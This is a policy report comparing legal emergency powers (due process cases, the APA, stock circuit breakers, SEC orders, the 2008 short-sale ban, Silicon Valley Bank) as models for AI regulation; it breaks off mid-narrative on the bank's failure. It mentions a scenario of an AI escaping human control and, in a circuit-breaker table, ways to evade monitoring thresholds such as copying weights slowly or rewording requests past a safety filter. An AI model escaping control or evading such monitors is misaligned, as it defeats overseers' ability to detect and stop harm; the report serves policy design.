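# Emergency powers of financial, drug and nuclear regulators as templates for AI

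## What an emergency power is and why AI raises the question

An emergency power is legal authority to act at once and postpone or skip the usual notice, hearing or rulemaking. Several US regulators hold one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a drug trial, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can bind a reactor's operator with an order before the operator has been heard. LSU Law Center's *Emergency Decisionmaking*, a short teaching page, summarizes the idea as "action first, review later". There is now an example in AI, a government order that took two of the company Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. Members of Congress have also proposed bills that would write an emergency power for AI into law.

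The case for emergency powers starts with how long ordinary rulemaking takes. A federal agency that wants to bind a whole industry normally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, answers them and then issues a final rule, a process called notice and comment. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 16 rules and found that they had taken about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14.

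That sample is small and old, but the steps behind it are still required. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) estimates how long they would take a hypothetical AI agency. The White House office that reviews significant rules can spend up to 90 days on the proposal. Public comment takes another 30 to 60 days, or up to 180 for a complicated rule, and review of the final text can take 90 more, all not counting drafting. To ask ten or more companies the same questions, the agency also needs a separate clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, though the steps they list add up to 268 when the final 60-day review is included.

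AI models change a good deal in the seven or eight months that two White House reviews and a short comment period can take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In November 2026 that length was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. At that rate it would roughly quadruple in seven or eight months.

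A steady trend, even a steep one, is mainly a reason to make rules faster, because an agency can see it coming. Emergency powers are for events whose timing nobody can predict. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, made an early case for planning around three of them. In the first, a developer lets a system automate AI research and the system becomes able to escape human control. In the second, a foreign actor steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In the third, users find a way around the safeguards of a released model and use it to develop biological weapons. The theft and the bypass require no change to the model, only a change in who holds it or what people know how to do with it, which could happen in an afternoon. Wasil and colleagues add that a leak of the weights may badly weaken the government's ability to respond, so a stop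 order issued after the theft may have little effect.

### Acting first and hearing later

An order against one company raises different constitutional questions from a rule that applies to everybody. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid federal and state government to take a person's property without "due process of law". According to FindLaw's *Procedural Due Process Under the Fifth Amendment*, due process does not require an agency to hold a hearing before it makes general regulations, but it may require one for an order that affects a few identifiable parties. Whether that hearing must come before the agency acts depends on several factors, including whether a court can review the action later. Emergency orders usually name one company, so they raise this question immediately.

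The leading answer comes from a dispute over poultry. On October 2, 1906, Chicago health inspectors went to a cold storage warehouse and demanded 47 barrels of poultry that they said had gone bad, so that they could destroy it. A city ordinance required inspectors to seize and destroy such food "forthwith" and did not provide for a hearing. When the company refused, the inspectors blocked all business at the warehouse until it gave in, and the company sued. It argued, among other things, that there was no emergency because the poultry would keep for three months in the cold, which left ample time to hear both sides.

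In the U.S. Supreme Court's *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), Justice Peckham rejected that argument. If a hearing always had to come first, he wrote, someone would have to guard the barrels until then, which would cost money and might fail. He left it largely to the legislature to judge whether the danger justified skipping the hearing.

But the owner kept a strong remedy. The inspectors' finding did not bind him. He could sue over the lost poultry, and the inspectors would lose unless they convinced a jury that it really had been unfit to eat. Peckham relied partly on a Massachusetts case about a horse that a board of health had ordered killed for glanders, a contagious disease. The judges there said that a legislature may leave officials who act without a hearing "to proceed at their peril". The U.S. Supreme Court also had hard words for the closure of the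 whole warehouse, which it thought arbitrary and "wholly indefensible". (The company had chosen not to press that point, so the remark decided nothing.)

Courts later applied the same reasoning to finance and medicine. A 1974 federal appeals opinion, excerpted by the legal research service Alexi, lists the poultry case alongside Supreme Court decisions on the seizure of assets (1947) and drugs (1950).

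The emergency exception to the requirement of a prior hearing is limited. Georgia used to suspend the licence of any uninsured driver who had an accident and did not post security, without first considering who was at fault. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971) the Supreme Court required a hearing before the suspension, and Justice Brennan excepted only "emergency situations (and this is not one)". Annenberg Classroom's *Notice And Hearing Required Before Home Is Seized* recounts that in 1993 the Court similarly required the government to give notice and a full hearing before seizing a home, unless the owner might destroy evidence or some other immediate harm might follow.

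Courts now sort such cases with a balancing test that Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, set out for the Supreme Court. Judges weigh three things:

1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk that the procedure used will produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would probably help;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of that extra safeguard.

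The Court ruled against George Eldridge, who had lost his disability benefits without an oral hearing. He would have received full back payments if he won his later hearing, the benefits did not depend on financial need, and the decision to end them was based mostly on doctors' written reports, which the Court thought reliable. But Powell acknowledged that a decision from the later hearing took more than a year, and he treated the length of a wrongful loss as an important factor. He also repeated that some form of hearing must come before anyone loses property permanently.

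Mark and Scher apply the test to a future licence for an AI model. They conclude that if the government had evidence of an impending emergency, a court would probably let it end the licence before a full hearing, since uncontrollable AI is far more dangerous than spoiled food. This seems right about the government's interest, but it doesn't address the risk of a mistake. Whether poultry has spoiled is fairly easy to establish, and a jury can judge it afterwards. A model's capabilities are harder to establish, and Kinniment and colleagues say in their title that measuring them is getting harder. The less reliable the evidence, the more there is to gain from letting the developer respond before the licence ends, even if it has only a day.

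The comparison with Eldridge also favours the developer in one respect, because nobody automatically repays a company for the weeks its product was off the market. But the warehouse case helps the government, because a model taken offline is still available for the hearing. The warehouse's lawyer complained that once the inspectors had destroyed the poultry, its owner could never prove it had been sound.

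### What the Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency skip

Due process is the constitutional minimum. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on how federal agencies make rules and orders, adds further requirements, with exceptions for urgent cases.

Under the "good cause" exception, an agency can issue a rule without notice and comment if it finds them "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" and gives its reasons in the rule. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) found that agencies had cited good cause for about 71 percent of the major interim final rules it reviewed. (An interim final rule takes effect first and usually collects comments afterwards.) Use of the exception peaked during the pandemic, in 2020 and 2021, and GAO says it then returned to more typical levels. The policy news service Legis1 notes that the share was 77 percent in 2012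 and concludes that the exception has become a standard tool of regulation. It reports that 99 percent of interim final rules now invite comments after they are issued, but doubts that these comments have much influence.

Courts are warier of good cause than these numbers suggest. The federal appeals court in Washington wrote in 2012 that it accepts good cause "only reluctantly". It can be more generous where security is at stake. In 2004 it upheld a rule on revoking pilots' certificates that agencies had issued without prior comment in 2003, more than a year after the September 11 attacks that prompted it. Good cause removes only the comment period, so a company can still challenge the rule in court as "arbitrary and capricious", meaning, roughly, that the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that its own evidence contradicts.

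Section 558(c) of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, in the National Archives' text, requires an agency to take two steps before it starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence. It must tell the holder in writing what facts may warrant the action, and give the holder a chance to show or achieve compliance. The agency may skip both steps if the holder acted wilfully, or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". That exception is broad, and it covers much of what licensing agencies do in emergencies.

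The same subsection also protects licence holders in a way that is easy to miss when drafting AI proposals. Under section 558(c), a licence for a continuing activity does not expire while a timely renewal application is pending. Mark and Scher suggest that AI licences should lapse unless the developer renews them in time, so that no developer gains an indefinite entitlement. But if the developer had applied in time, an agency that wanted a doubtful model offline could not wait for the licence to expire. It would have to decide the application or suspend the licence, unless Congress wrote a different rule.

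All these exceptions shorten a procedure without creating a power. Section 558(b) bars an agency from issuing any order outside the authority that Congress has delegated to it, and an AI developer holds no general federal licence that an agency could suspend. Recent Supreme Court decisions make it harder for agencies to fill this gap by interpreting existing statutes broadly. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), agencies have needed clear authorization from Congress for decisions of major economic or political significance, and since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of its own statute. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency had authority to restrict frontier models (the most capable general AI models) in general. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey of older statutes that might apply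 to AI, also concludes that they could not support a full oversight regime, though it finds several that could support part of one.

### Four kinds of power

Regulators use the word "emergency" for measures that work quite differently.

- An automatic halt takes effect when a measured quantity crosses a line. A stock market circuit breaker stops trading when prices move by a set amount, and no official has to decide anything that day.
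- A discretionary stop order depends on an official's judgment about a particular case. With a clinical hold, the FDA orders that a drug trial may not start or must stop.
- A temporary permission makes the government say yes sooner. Under an emergency use authorization, the FDA allows the use of an unapproved product during a declared emergency.
- Compulsory reporting stops and permits nothing, but it gives officials facts they would otherwise lack. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, relied on the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report safety test results to the Commerce Department.

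Discretionary stop orders raise most of the constitutional difficulty, because only they take something valuable from a named company based on a judgment it has had no chance to contest. An automatic halt is a general rule that regulators can adopt through the ordinary process years before an emergency. A temporary permission takes nothing from the company that receives it. Reporting takes up a company's time and requires it to give up some secrecy, but its product stays on the market.

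### Seven questions for every case

Powers from such different fields are easier to compare if we ask the same questions about each. The answers are unusually clear for Chicago's ordinance, as the U.S. Supreme Court read it.

| Question | Chicago's food ordinance |
|---|---|
| What triggers the power? | Food that is putrid, decayed, poisoned or infected |
| Who decides? | A city inspector, on the spot |
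| On what evidence? | The inspector's own finding |
| How fast? | At once |
| How far does it reach? | The bad food, and not the rest of the business |
| How does it end? | With destruction, which nobody can reverse |
| Who reviews it? | A jury, if the owner sues |

The answers depend on one another. Chicago could trust a single inspector with an irreversible decision because the trigger was a physical fact that a jury could check later. If the trigger is a forecast, such as the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, a jury has no such fact to check. It then matters more who makes the forecast, what evidence they must have, and how soon the order ends if that evidence does not hold up.

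## Stock market circuit breakers

The US stock exchanges wrote their own circuit breakers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, approved them. The broadest one automatically halts trading in every stock, whereas officials had to decide on the SEC's 2008 ban on short selling during a crisis.

### The market-wide rule

Circuit breakers halt trading when the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of about 500 large US companies, falls 7%, 13% or 20% below its close on the previous day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by exchanges and trading firms, describes the steps. Before the market opens, a central data system calculates the index value for each of the three levels. From 9:30 a.m., the system receives a new index value every second. If the index reaches one of the levels, the system sends a message,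 and the exchanges halt trading in every stock they list.

Suppose that the S&P 500 closed yesterday at 6,000.

- At 5,580, down 7%, trading stops for 15 minutes.
- At 5,220, down 13%, it stops for another 15 minutes.
- At 4,800, down 20%, the market closes for the day.

Each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day. If the index fell to 5,580 at 10:00, trading would stop until 10:15. If it then recovered to 5,700 and fell to 5,580 again, trading would continue. From 3:25 p.m. the 7% and 13% levels no longer trigger halts, so that the market can have an orderly close at 4:00. A fall to 5,220 at 3:30 would not stop trading, but a fall to 4,800 still would.

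The halts are meant to give buyers time to appear. A notice in the Federal Register (2011) calls them a "speed bump" for extremely rapid declines and says they were never intended to keep the market from reaching new price levels.

### Price bands for single stocks

A single stock can crash while the index hardly moves, so the exchanges also run a system called limit up-limit down (LULD), which keeps each stock's price inside a moving band. According to the LULD Plan website, the middle of the band is the stock's average price over the past five minutes. The band extends 5% either way for most large companies and 10% for most smaller ones.

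If a large company's stock has averaged $25, it can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $23.75, traders have 15 seconds to buy up or cancel the offers at that price. If they don't, the stock's main exchange pauses trading in it for five minutes, and may extend the pause by another five. The same process applies in reverse when a price rises sharply.

### How the exchanges found their thresholds

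On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6%. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady concluded that "chaos and system failure" had in effect halted the market, and that it would be far better to design coordinated halts in advance.

The exchanges adopted circuit breakers in 1988, with triggers at falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, which were then 12% and 19%. But share prices rose, and by July 1996 a fall of 250 points was only 4.5%, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the order that made the current rule permanent. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but they were still too low. On October 27 of that year trading stopped at 2:36 p.m., with the Dow down about 4.5%. Trading resumed at 3:06, but the Dow kept falling,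 and the market closed for the day at 3:30 with a loss of 7.2%.

This was a false alarm. SEC staff noted that the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they saw little sign that the market was running out of buyers. In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds and set them much higher, at 10%, 20% and 30%.

The next failure was a missed alarm. At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to account for 9% of all trading in the contract. As the blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains, the selling increased the volume of trading, so the program sold faster still. By 2:45 the Dow was down about 9%, and some shares had changed hands for a penny. Stock trading continued, because the fall never reached 10%. (Even a 10%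 fall would not have stopped it, since that trigger ceased to apply at 2:30 p.m.)

The futures market did stop. CME, the exchange where E-minis trade, had its own automatic pause, which halted the contract for five seconds at 2:45:28. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* recounts that buyers then came back and prices began to recover, although the fund's program kept selling until 2:51. The recovery therefore can't have been due to the end of that selling, which makes this the best piece of evidence that a very short pause can work. CME Group (2010) also credited the pause with the rally, though it was praising its own mechanism. The market was still fragile afterwards. The futures industry association FIA reported that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting to trade than before.

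In June 2010 the SEC approved five-minute halts for any stock that moved 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. The price bands later replaced these halts. In 2012 the SEC also approved the present market-wide triggers of 7%, 13% and 20%.

On August 24, 2015, after a steep fall at the opening, the price bands paused trading in hundreds of stocks and funds, but the market-wide breaker did not trip. The company that calculates the S&P 500 later changed its method to use prices from all exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange believes the change helped the index reflect the market accurately when the breaker tripped in March 2020.

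### The four halts of March 2020

As the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days within two weeks. The Working Group's report lists the times and losses.

| Day in March 2020 | Trading stopped at | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

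The circuit breakers worked. More than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading in time, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The weak point was CME's manual halt of the related futures. Its staff acted about a minute late, after hearing the news on a conference call, and some 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

It is less clear whether the halts calmed the market. The Working Group concluded that they did, because prices swung less afterwards. The SEC called this evidence inconclusive. Prices normally swing most just after the opening and then settle, and three of the halts came so early that there was almost no earlier trading to compare with. The SEC concluded only that the halts had done no apparent harm. Markets Media's *Circuit Breakers Effective for Managing Volatility* (2022) reported a finding by the World Federation of Exchanges,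 the exchanges' own trade body, that returns stabilized on average.

When the SEC made the rule permanent in 2022, it added useful testing and review requirements. The most important trading firms must take part in a test every year. After any halt, the exchanges have six months to send the SEC an analysis with recommendations. They must also review any market fall of more than 5%, even if it doesn't trigger a halt. PolicyRisk's *NYSE Tweaks Trading Halt Rules for Smoother Market Data* summarizes 2025 rules that let the New York Stock Exchange announce a halt on its own data feeds or a public website if the central system fails.

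### The magnet effect

The main objection to circuit breakers is that they can bring on the crash they are meant to interrupt. Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts, and their selling pushes the price towards the trigger. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out a theory of this "magnet effect" in 1994.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models the same market with and without a circuit breaker. Investors can't sell during a halt, whatever the news, so owning shares when a halt begins is riskier. As the price nears the trigger, some investors want to own fewer shares, and the price has to fall until others are willing to buy them, which brings it even closer to the trigger.

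They then looked for this pattern in E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020. As the market came closer to a trigger, prices became more volatile, returns became more skewed towards losses, and more people traded. This agrees with the model, but markets are turbulent during any steep fall, so it is hard to know how much of the turbulence the breaker caused.

In January 2016 China introduced a breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an MIT business school article about Chen's research, reports that the breaker tripped on two of its first four days and that the authorities soon abolished it. The study *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilize the market, delayed price adjustments and contributed to volatility. Chen thinks the 5% trigger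 was much too tight because Chinese share prices move more than American ones on ordinary news.

The Working Group concluded that the American triggers at 7% and 13% have no magnet effect, mainly because the index kept falling after each halt in March 2020 and settled at levels unrelated to either trigger. This argument is weak because the magnet effect concerns what traders do before a halt, and on three of the four days with halts they had less than six minutes to act. The same report contains better evidence. On March 11 the index fell 6.07% and then turned around without reaching the trigger. On March 18, when traders had all morning to see the halt coming, the index fell gradually, with no sudden drop just before the halt. Two days are not many, but they suggest that a trigger that the market rarely approaches does little harm.

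Some researchers would change the trigger. Chen advises against relying on price alone and would look for direct signs that the market has stopped working. He saw no obvious ones in March 2020 and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, finds that a halt causes fewer side effects if it is triggered by how violently prices are moving rather than how far they have fallen. In *Breaking news*, Winkelmann and Yao (2026) studied E-mini halts that came immediately after economic data releases and found that prices then mostly overshot the level the news justified. They describe a trade-off in which a simple, transparent rule sometimes halts trading just when prices need to adjust to real information.

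### When the traders are AI agents

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested how well these rules work with AI traders. They asked three language models how they would trade a stock in various situations, and then filled a simulated market with hundreds of agents that followed the models' answers. After one fake headline, all three models sold everything they held. With 400 agents, the market crashed in every run.

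The price bands did not help. They never paused trading in 300 runs with the fake headline and 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, and the middle of the band is a five-minute average of the price, so the band fell along with the price.

Another automatic rule did much better. It froze the agents' orders whenever the price moved within a minute by more than three times its normal variation, and it ran outside the language model, so it didn't have to wait for the model's output. It reduced the average fall after the headline from about 9.6% to 1.1%. It also caused some false alarms. In a calm hour, it halted agents based on DeepSeek's model 0.6 times on average and those based on Google's Gemini 2.4 times. A looser threshold of five times the normal variation cut these averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

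The outcome also depended on what the agents did when they hit a limit. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent a "stop-loss", an order to sell after a 3% loss, 400 of 450 price shocks grew into falls of more than half, because each wave of selling pushed more agents past their limits. A limit that only stopped the agent from trading caused no such cascade.

These results come from simulations and depend on the agents acting at about the same time. When each agent decided on its own schedule, every one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, though 600 still crashed it in 97%.

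### A circuit breaker for AI

An AI circuit breaker would cut off agents, computing power or access to a model when a measured quantity crossed a set threshold. Financial regulators already require something similar inside individual firms. Wang and Saxena point out that an SEC rule makes brokers block orders above preset limits, and that EU rules require algorithmic traders to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. A developer or cloud company could write comparable limits into its own systems and contracts without a new law, but an industry-wide limit would probably need one, because no agency has general authority over frontier models.

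The hard part is finding a number that could do the job of the S&P 500. Four candidates seem plausible.

| Measured quantity | Danger it might reveal | Innocent cause | How to stay under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaving the servers that hold a model's weights | Theft of the weights | A planned move to another data center | Copy slowly |
| Messages and requests sent by agents | Agents setting one another off | A popular new product | Spread the agents over many accounts |
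| Computing power used by one project | AI research running without supervision | A scheduled training run | Split the work between cloud companies |
| Requests blocked by a safety filter | Users seeking help with a weapon | A stricter filter | Word requests so that the filter misses them |

Outgoing data looks like the best of these. The weights of a frontier model are a very large file, there are few good reasons to move them, and a machine can count bytes without judging anyone's intent. Blocked requests look like the worst, because the count would fall when users found a way around the filter, which is when the alarm should go off.

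The S&P 500 is also harder to distort than any of these. The Working Group preferred an index to any single traded product because one large order can briefly distort a product's price, while an index of 500 companies is much harder to move. The company that calculates the index also doesn't run the exchanges that have to halt. An AI developer would count its own traffic, with its own revenue at stake. A cloud company or some other outsider would be a safer choice to do the counting, though cloud companies also lose money during a halt.

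A rival or a hostile government could shut down an AI service by flooding it with requests until it hit a traffic limit. This would cost far less than setting off a stock market circuit breaker, because a manipulator would normally have to sell an enormous quantity of shares at falling prices to push the S&P 500 down 7%. Limits on single accounts would be harder to abuse this way than one limit for the whole service, but they are easier to evade.

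Someone also has to choose the threshold. The S&P 500 has fallen by 7% or more in a day only 16 times since 1962, so the exchanges could estimate how often their trigger would trip. Nobody has such a record for AI agents. A fixed threshold would also go out of date, as the 250-point trigger did within eight years, and AI computing use grows much faster than share prices. A threshold relative to recent use would keep up, but it could miss a steady build-up, as the price bands missed the simulated crash. It seems sensible to use both kinds, and to run them for some months without halting anything to see how often they would have tripped.

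A short pause helps most when the danger reinforces itself, as it did in the flash crash and would if thousands of AI agents were reacting to one another's output. Stopping all the agents for a few minutes could break the loop, provided they didn't restart with the same instructions and message queue.

Many AI dangers would remain after a 15-minute halt. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, it can do so just as well after a pause. In March 2020 the index fell to new lows after every halt, because the pandemic continued. The halts were still defensible, because the exchanges wanted only to give people time to think. A pause for AI would be useful if someone with the authority to act were ready to use the time, but otherwise it would only delay the harm.

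This affects how a halt should end. Stock trading resumes after a set time, which protects companies and investors from a long closure. The same rule makes sense for agent traffic. But when large amounts of data are leaving the servers that hold a model's weights, an automatic restart would let a thief continue after a short wait. In that case, the connection should stay closed until someone has checked what was being copied. The developer loses little, because customers can keep using the model while nobody can copy it.

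Stopping AI agents in the middle of a task is more awkward than halting trading. When a stock market halts, everyone keeps the shares they had. An agent stopped halfway through a payment or a software update may leave problems that still need fixing, just as a reactor still needs cooling after an automatic shutdown. A circuit breaker for agents would therefore need a safe stopping point for each kind of task, designed and tested beforehand.

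## Emergency orders by securities and banking regulators

A circuit breaker stops trading for minutes or, at most, the rest of the day. To stop it for longer, the SEC has to issue an order under section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* sets out three kinds of order, none of which requires notice or a hearing first.

| Order | Longest duration | Role of the President |
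|---|---|---|
| Suspend trading in one security | 10 business days | None |
| Suspend all trading | 90 calendar days | Must first say that he does not disapprove, and can end it later |
| Change or suspend other market rules in an emergency | 10 business days, or 30 calendar days if the SEC finds that the emergency continues | Can end it |

The SEC can suspend trading in a single stock whenever it believes that the public interest and the protection of investors require it. Securities Lawyer 101 (2026), a law firm's website, says that the SEC could use this power against companies linked to the Chinese military without any new rule or law. An order changing the market's rules requires an "emergency", meaning a major disturbance such as sudden and excessive price swings, or a substantial threat of such swings.

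A company can challenge an order in a federal appeals court, but the judges may not pause it unless they find, after a hearing, that the SEC acted arbitrarily or unlawfully. By then a ten-day order will usually have expired, so the time limits are companies' main protection. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a U.S. House committee report on the *Emergency Securities Response Act* (2001) proposed letting emergency orders last 30 business days, and in some circumstances 90 calendar days. When Congress rewrote the provision in 2004, it chose the shorter limits in the table.

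### Thirty-seven suspensions in a row

The SEC got around the ten-day limit in the 1970s by issuing one suspension order after another. In April 1975 it suspended trading in Canadian Javelin, a company whose shares Canadian police suspected were being manipulated. It issued 37 consecutive orders, which kept the stock off the market for a year. It had done much the same to the company in 1973 and 1974.

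Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 shares and had traded many more, sued. The SEC offered him a hearing and then didn't hold it. He argued his own case before the U.S. Supreme Court and won in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Sloan* (1978). Justice Rehnquist called even a ten-day suspension "an awesome power", because the SEC can impose it without notice, a hearing or findings based on a record. He held that the SEC could not issue a second order on the same facts, even if it reconsidered every ten days whether the public interest required one. It could issue a new order if it discovered a new scheme.

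The SEC replied that it had read the law this way since 1944 and that its other remedies were too slow. Rehnquist answered that Congress had evidently thought ten days enough to gather evidence and prepare those other remedies, such as an injunction. He added that the SEC could also tell investors what it knew and let them decide. Justice Brennan agreed with the result but thought his colleagues had been too gentle with the SEC. He wrote that the SEC had suspended one stock for 13 years and, as far as the record showed, never revealed its reasons.

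The ten-day limit is workable because the SEC has something to do on the eleventh day. It can go to court, or it can hold a hearing and suspend the stock's registration for up to a year. An AI regulator with a ten-day stop order and no slower power behind it would face the same temptation to issue another order, and then another. (Other agencies have also renewed emergency measures again and again.)

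### The 2008 ban on short selling

In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and the shares of other financial companies fell steeply. Regulators blamed part of the fall on short selling, in which an investor borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back more cheaply. They feared that a bank's falling share price would frighten its lenders and depositors into withdrawing their money, which could bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived.

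On the evening of September 18, hours after Britain announced a similar ban, the SEC used its emergency power to prohibit short sales of financial stocks, effective immediately. In its press release, the SEC (2008) acknowledged that short selling normally makes prices more accurate and shares easier to trade, but said that "unbridled short selling" now seemed to be pushing prices below what the companies were worth.

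The SEC had drawn up the order in a hurry. It said the order covered 799 stocks but listed only 797 (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang 2013, *Shackling Short Sellers*). Three days later the SEC handed the list over to the stock exchanges, which added financial companies it had overlooked and industrial companies with large finance arms, such as General Electric and General Motors. The list eventually had more than 900 names. Eight companies asked to be removed, including a few brokers and asset managers that earned money from short selling and may have worried about looking hypocritical.

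The ban had a well-designed ending. When its first ten business days ran out on October 2, the SEC extended it to October 17 or to three business days after Congress passed the bank bailout, whichever came first. President Bush signed the bailout on October 3, so the ban ended on the night of October 8, after 14 trading days.

### What the ban did to the market

Boehmer and colleagues paired each of 727 banned stocks with a stock on the same exchange that was about equal in size and trading volume but that investors could still sell short. They then measured how the difference within each pair changed when the ban began and ended. This removes the influence of anything that affected both stocks alike, such as the general panic.

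Among the largest banned stocks, short sales fell from 28.2% of trading to 6.6%. Trading also became much more expensive. An investor who bought $10,000 of such a stock and immediately sold it would have lost about $29 in ordinary weeks that autumn and $76 during the ban. For the matching stocks, the cost rose only from $23 to $30. The cost of trading the banned stocks began to fall as soon as the ban ended, so the crisis alone probably doesn't explain the increase.

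The ban probably did this damage by driving out many traders, mostly using algorithms, who stood ready to buy and sell shares but were not registered as market makers. The SEC had exempted only registered market makers. The other traders could no longer sell shares they did not own, so they couldn't serve buyers.

The ban's effect on share prices is harder to determine. The banned stocks gained 6.7% on its first day, against 3.5% for the matching stocks, but news of the bailout came out at the same time. Boehmer and colleagues therefore looked at 62 stocks that joined the list later, many of them industrial companies that had little to gain from a bailout. These stocks got no boost and did worse than their matches while the ban lasted. Barr (2008) reported in *Fortune* that financial shares as a whole lost a quarter of their value in those three weeks.

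Short-selling bans in other countries offer a check, because they began and ended on different dates and often had nothing to do with a bailout. *Short-Selling Bans around the World* (Beber and Pagano, 2011) covers more than 16,000 stocks in 30 countries from January 2008 to June 2009. Bans made trading more expensive and made prices slower to reflect bad news. They did not support prices, except possibly in the United States. Where regulators only required short sellers to disclose their positions, trading became cheaper.

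Beber and Pagano found that the bans harmed small stocks most, while Boehmer and colleagues found almost no harm to the smallest American ones. Boehmer and colleagues point out that Japan and South Korea, which had lengthy bans on all stocks, account for 62% of the ban days in the international data, while the United States accounts for only 1%.

The bans were meant to make banks safer, but the evidence that they did is mixed. *Short-Selling Bans and Bank Stability* (Beber, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) studied the bans of 2008 and those of the eurozone crisis in 2011. It found that the estimated risk of default rose more at financial institutions under a ban than at others, and most at the weakest. This could be because regulators protect the banks that are already in the most trouble. Beber and colleagues tried to account for that by comparing institutions of similar size and risk, and by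 predicting the 2011 bans from how readily each regulator had used them in 2008. *The Impact of the 2011 Short-Sale Ban on Financial Stability* (Arce and Mayordomo, 2016) found the opposite in Spain, where default risk fell most at the banks that short sellers had bet against most heavily. That result covers only one ban in one country, but it fits the regulators' theory, which may therefore hold in some cases. The evidence that the bans harmed trading is much stronger than the evidence that they made banks safer.

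SEC officials came to regret the ban. Christopher Cox, the chairman, had promised that the order would "restore equilibrium to markets", but on December 31 he told Reuters that, on balance, "the commission would not do it again". ProPublica reported that he admitted giving in to "intense pressure" from Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Federal Reserve Chairman Ben Bernanke. An SEC commissioner later said in a speech that the benefits "did not materialize but the costs clearly did".

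An emergency order against an AI model could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model turns out to be very good at breaking into computer systems, and the government cuts off access for everyone except a list of approved security companies. The volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software would probably not be on the list, although they have to fix many of the flaws the model can exploit. Attackers who had already copied the model, or had another one nearly as good, would carry on. Officials writing such an order cannot find out in a single evening who is doing useful work with the model. They should at least have a quick way to add people to the list, as the exchanges did with stocks, and should consider whether disclosure would be enough.

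### Silicon Valley Bank

Paulson and Bernanke had no formal say in the 2008 ban, because Section 12(k) requires the SEC to consult the Treasury and the Federal Reserve only before it closes the whole market. In banking, the law gives several institutions a vote, and in March 2023 they had to vote within a weekend.

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. More than 90% of its deposits exceeded the $250,000 federal insurance limit, so its customers had strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

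- **Wednesday, March 8.** After the stock market closed, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise new capital.
- **Thursday, March 9.** Investors urged their start-ups to get out, and customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. According to the California regulator's closure order, the bank ended the day almost $1 billion short of cash. It tried to borrow from the Federal Reserve that evening but couldn't get enough collateral in place in time.
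- **Friday, March 10.** The bank expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion that day. California closed it in the morning and appointed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, as receiver. A receiver takes control of a failed company, runs or sells what it can, and pays those it owes. The FDIC promised insured depositors their money by Monday. Everybody else would have to wait for at least part of theirs.
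- **Saturday and Sunday, March 11 and 12.** The FDIC looked for a buyer and found no acceptable offer. Start-ups wondered how to pay their staff, and regulators worried that customers of other banks would run on Monday. At 6:15 p.m. on Sunday, Washington time, the government announced that all depositors would have all their money the next morning.

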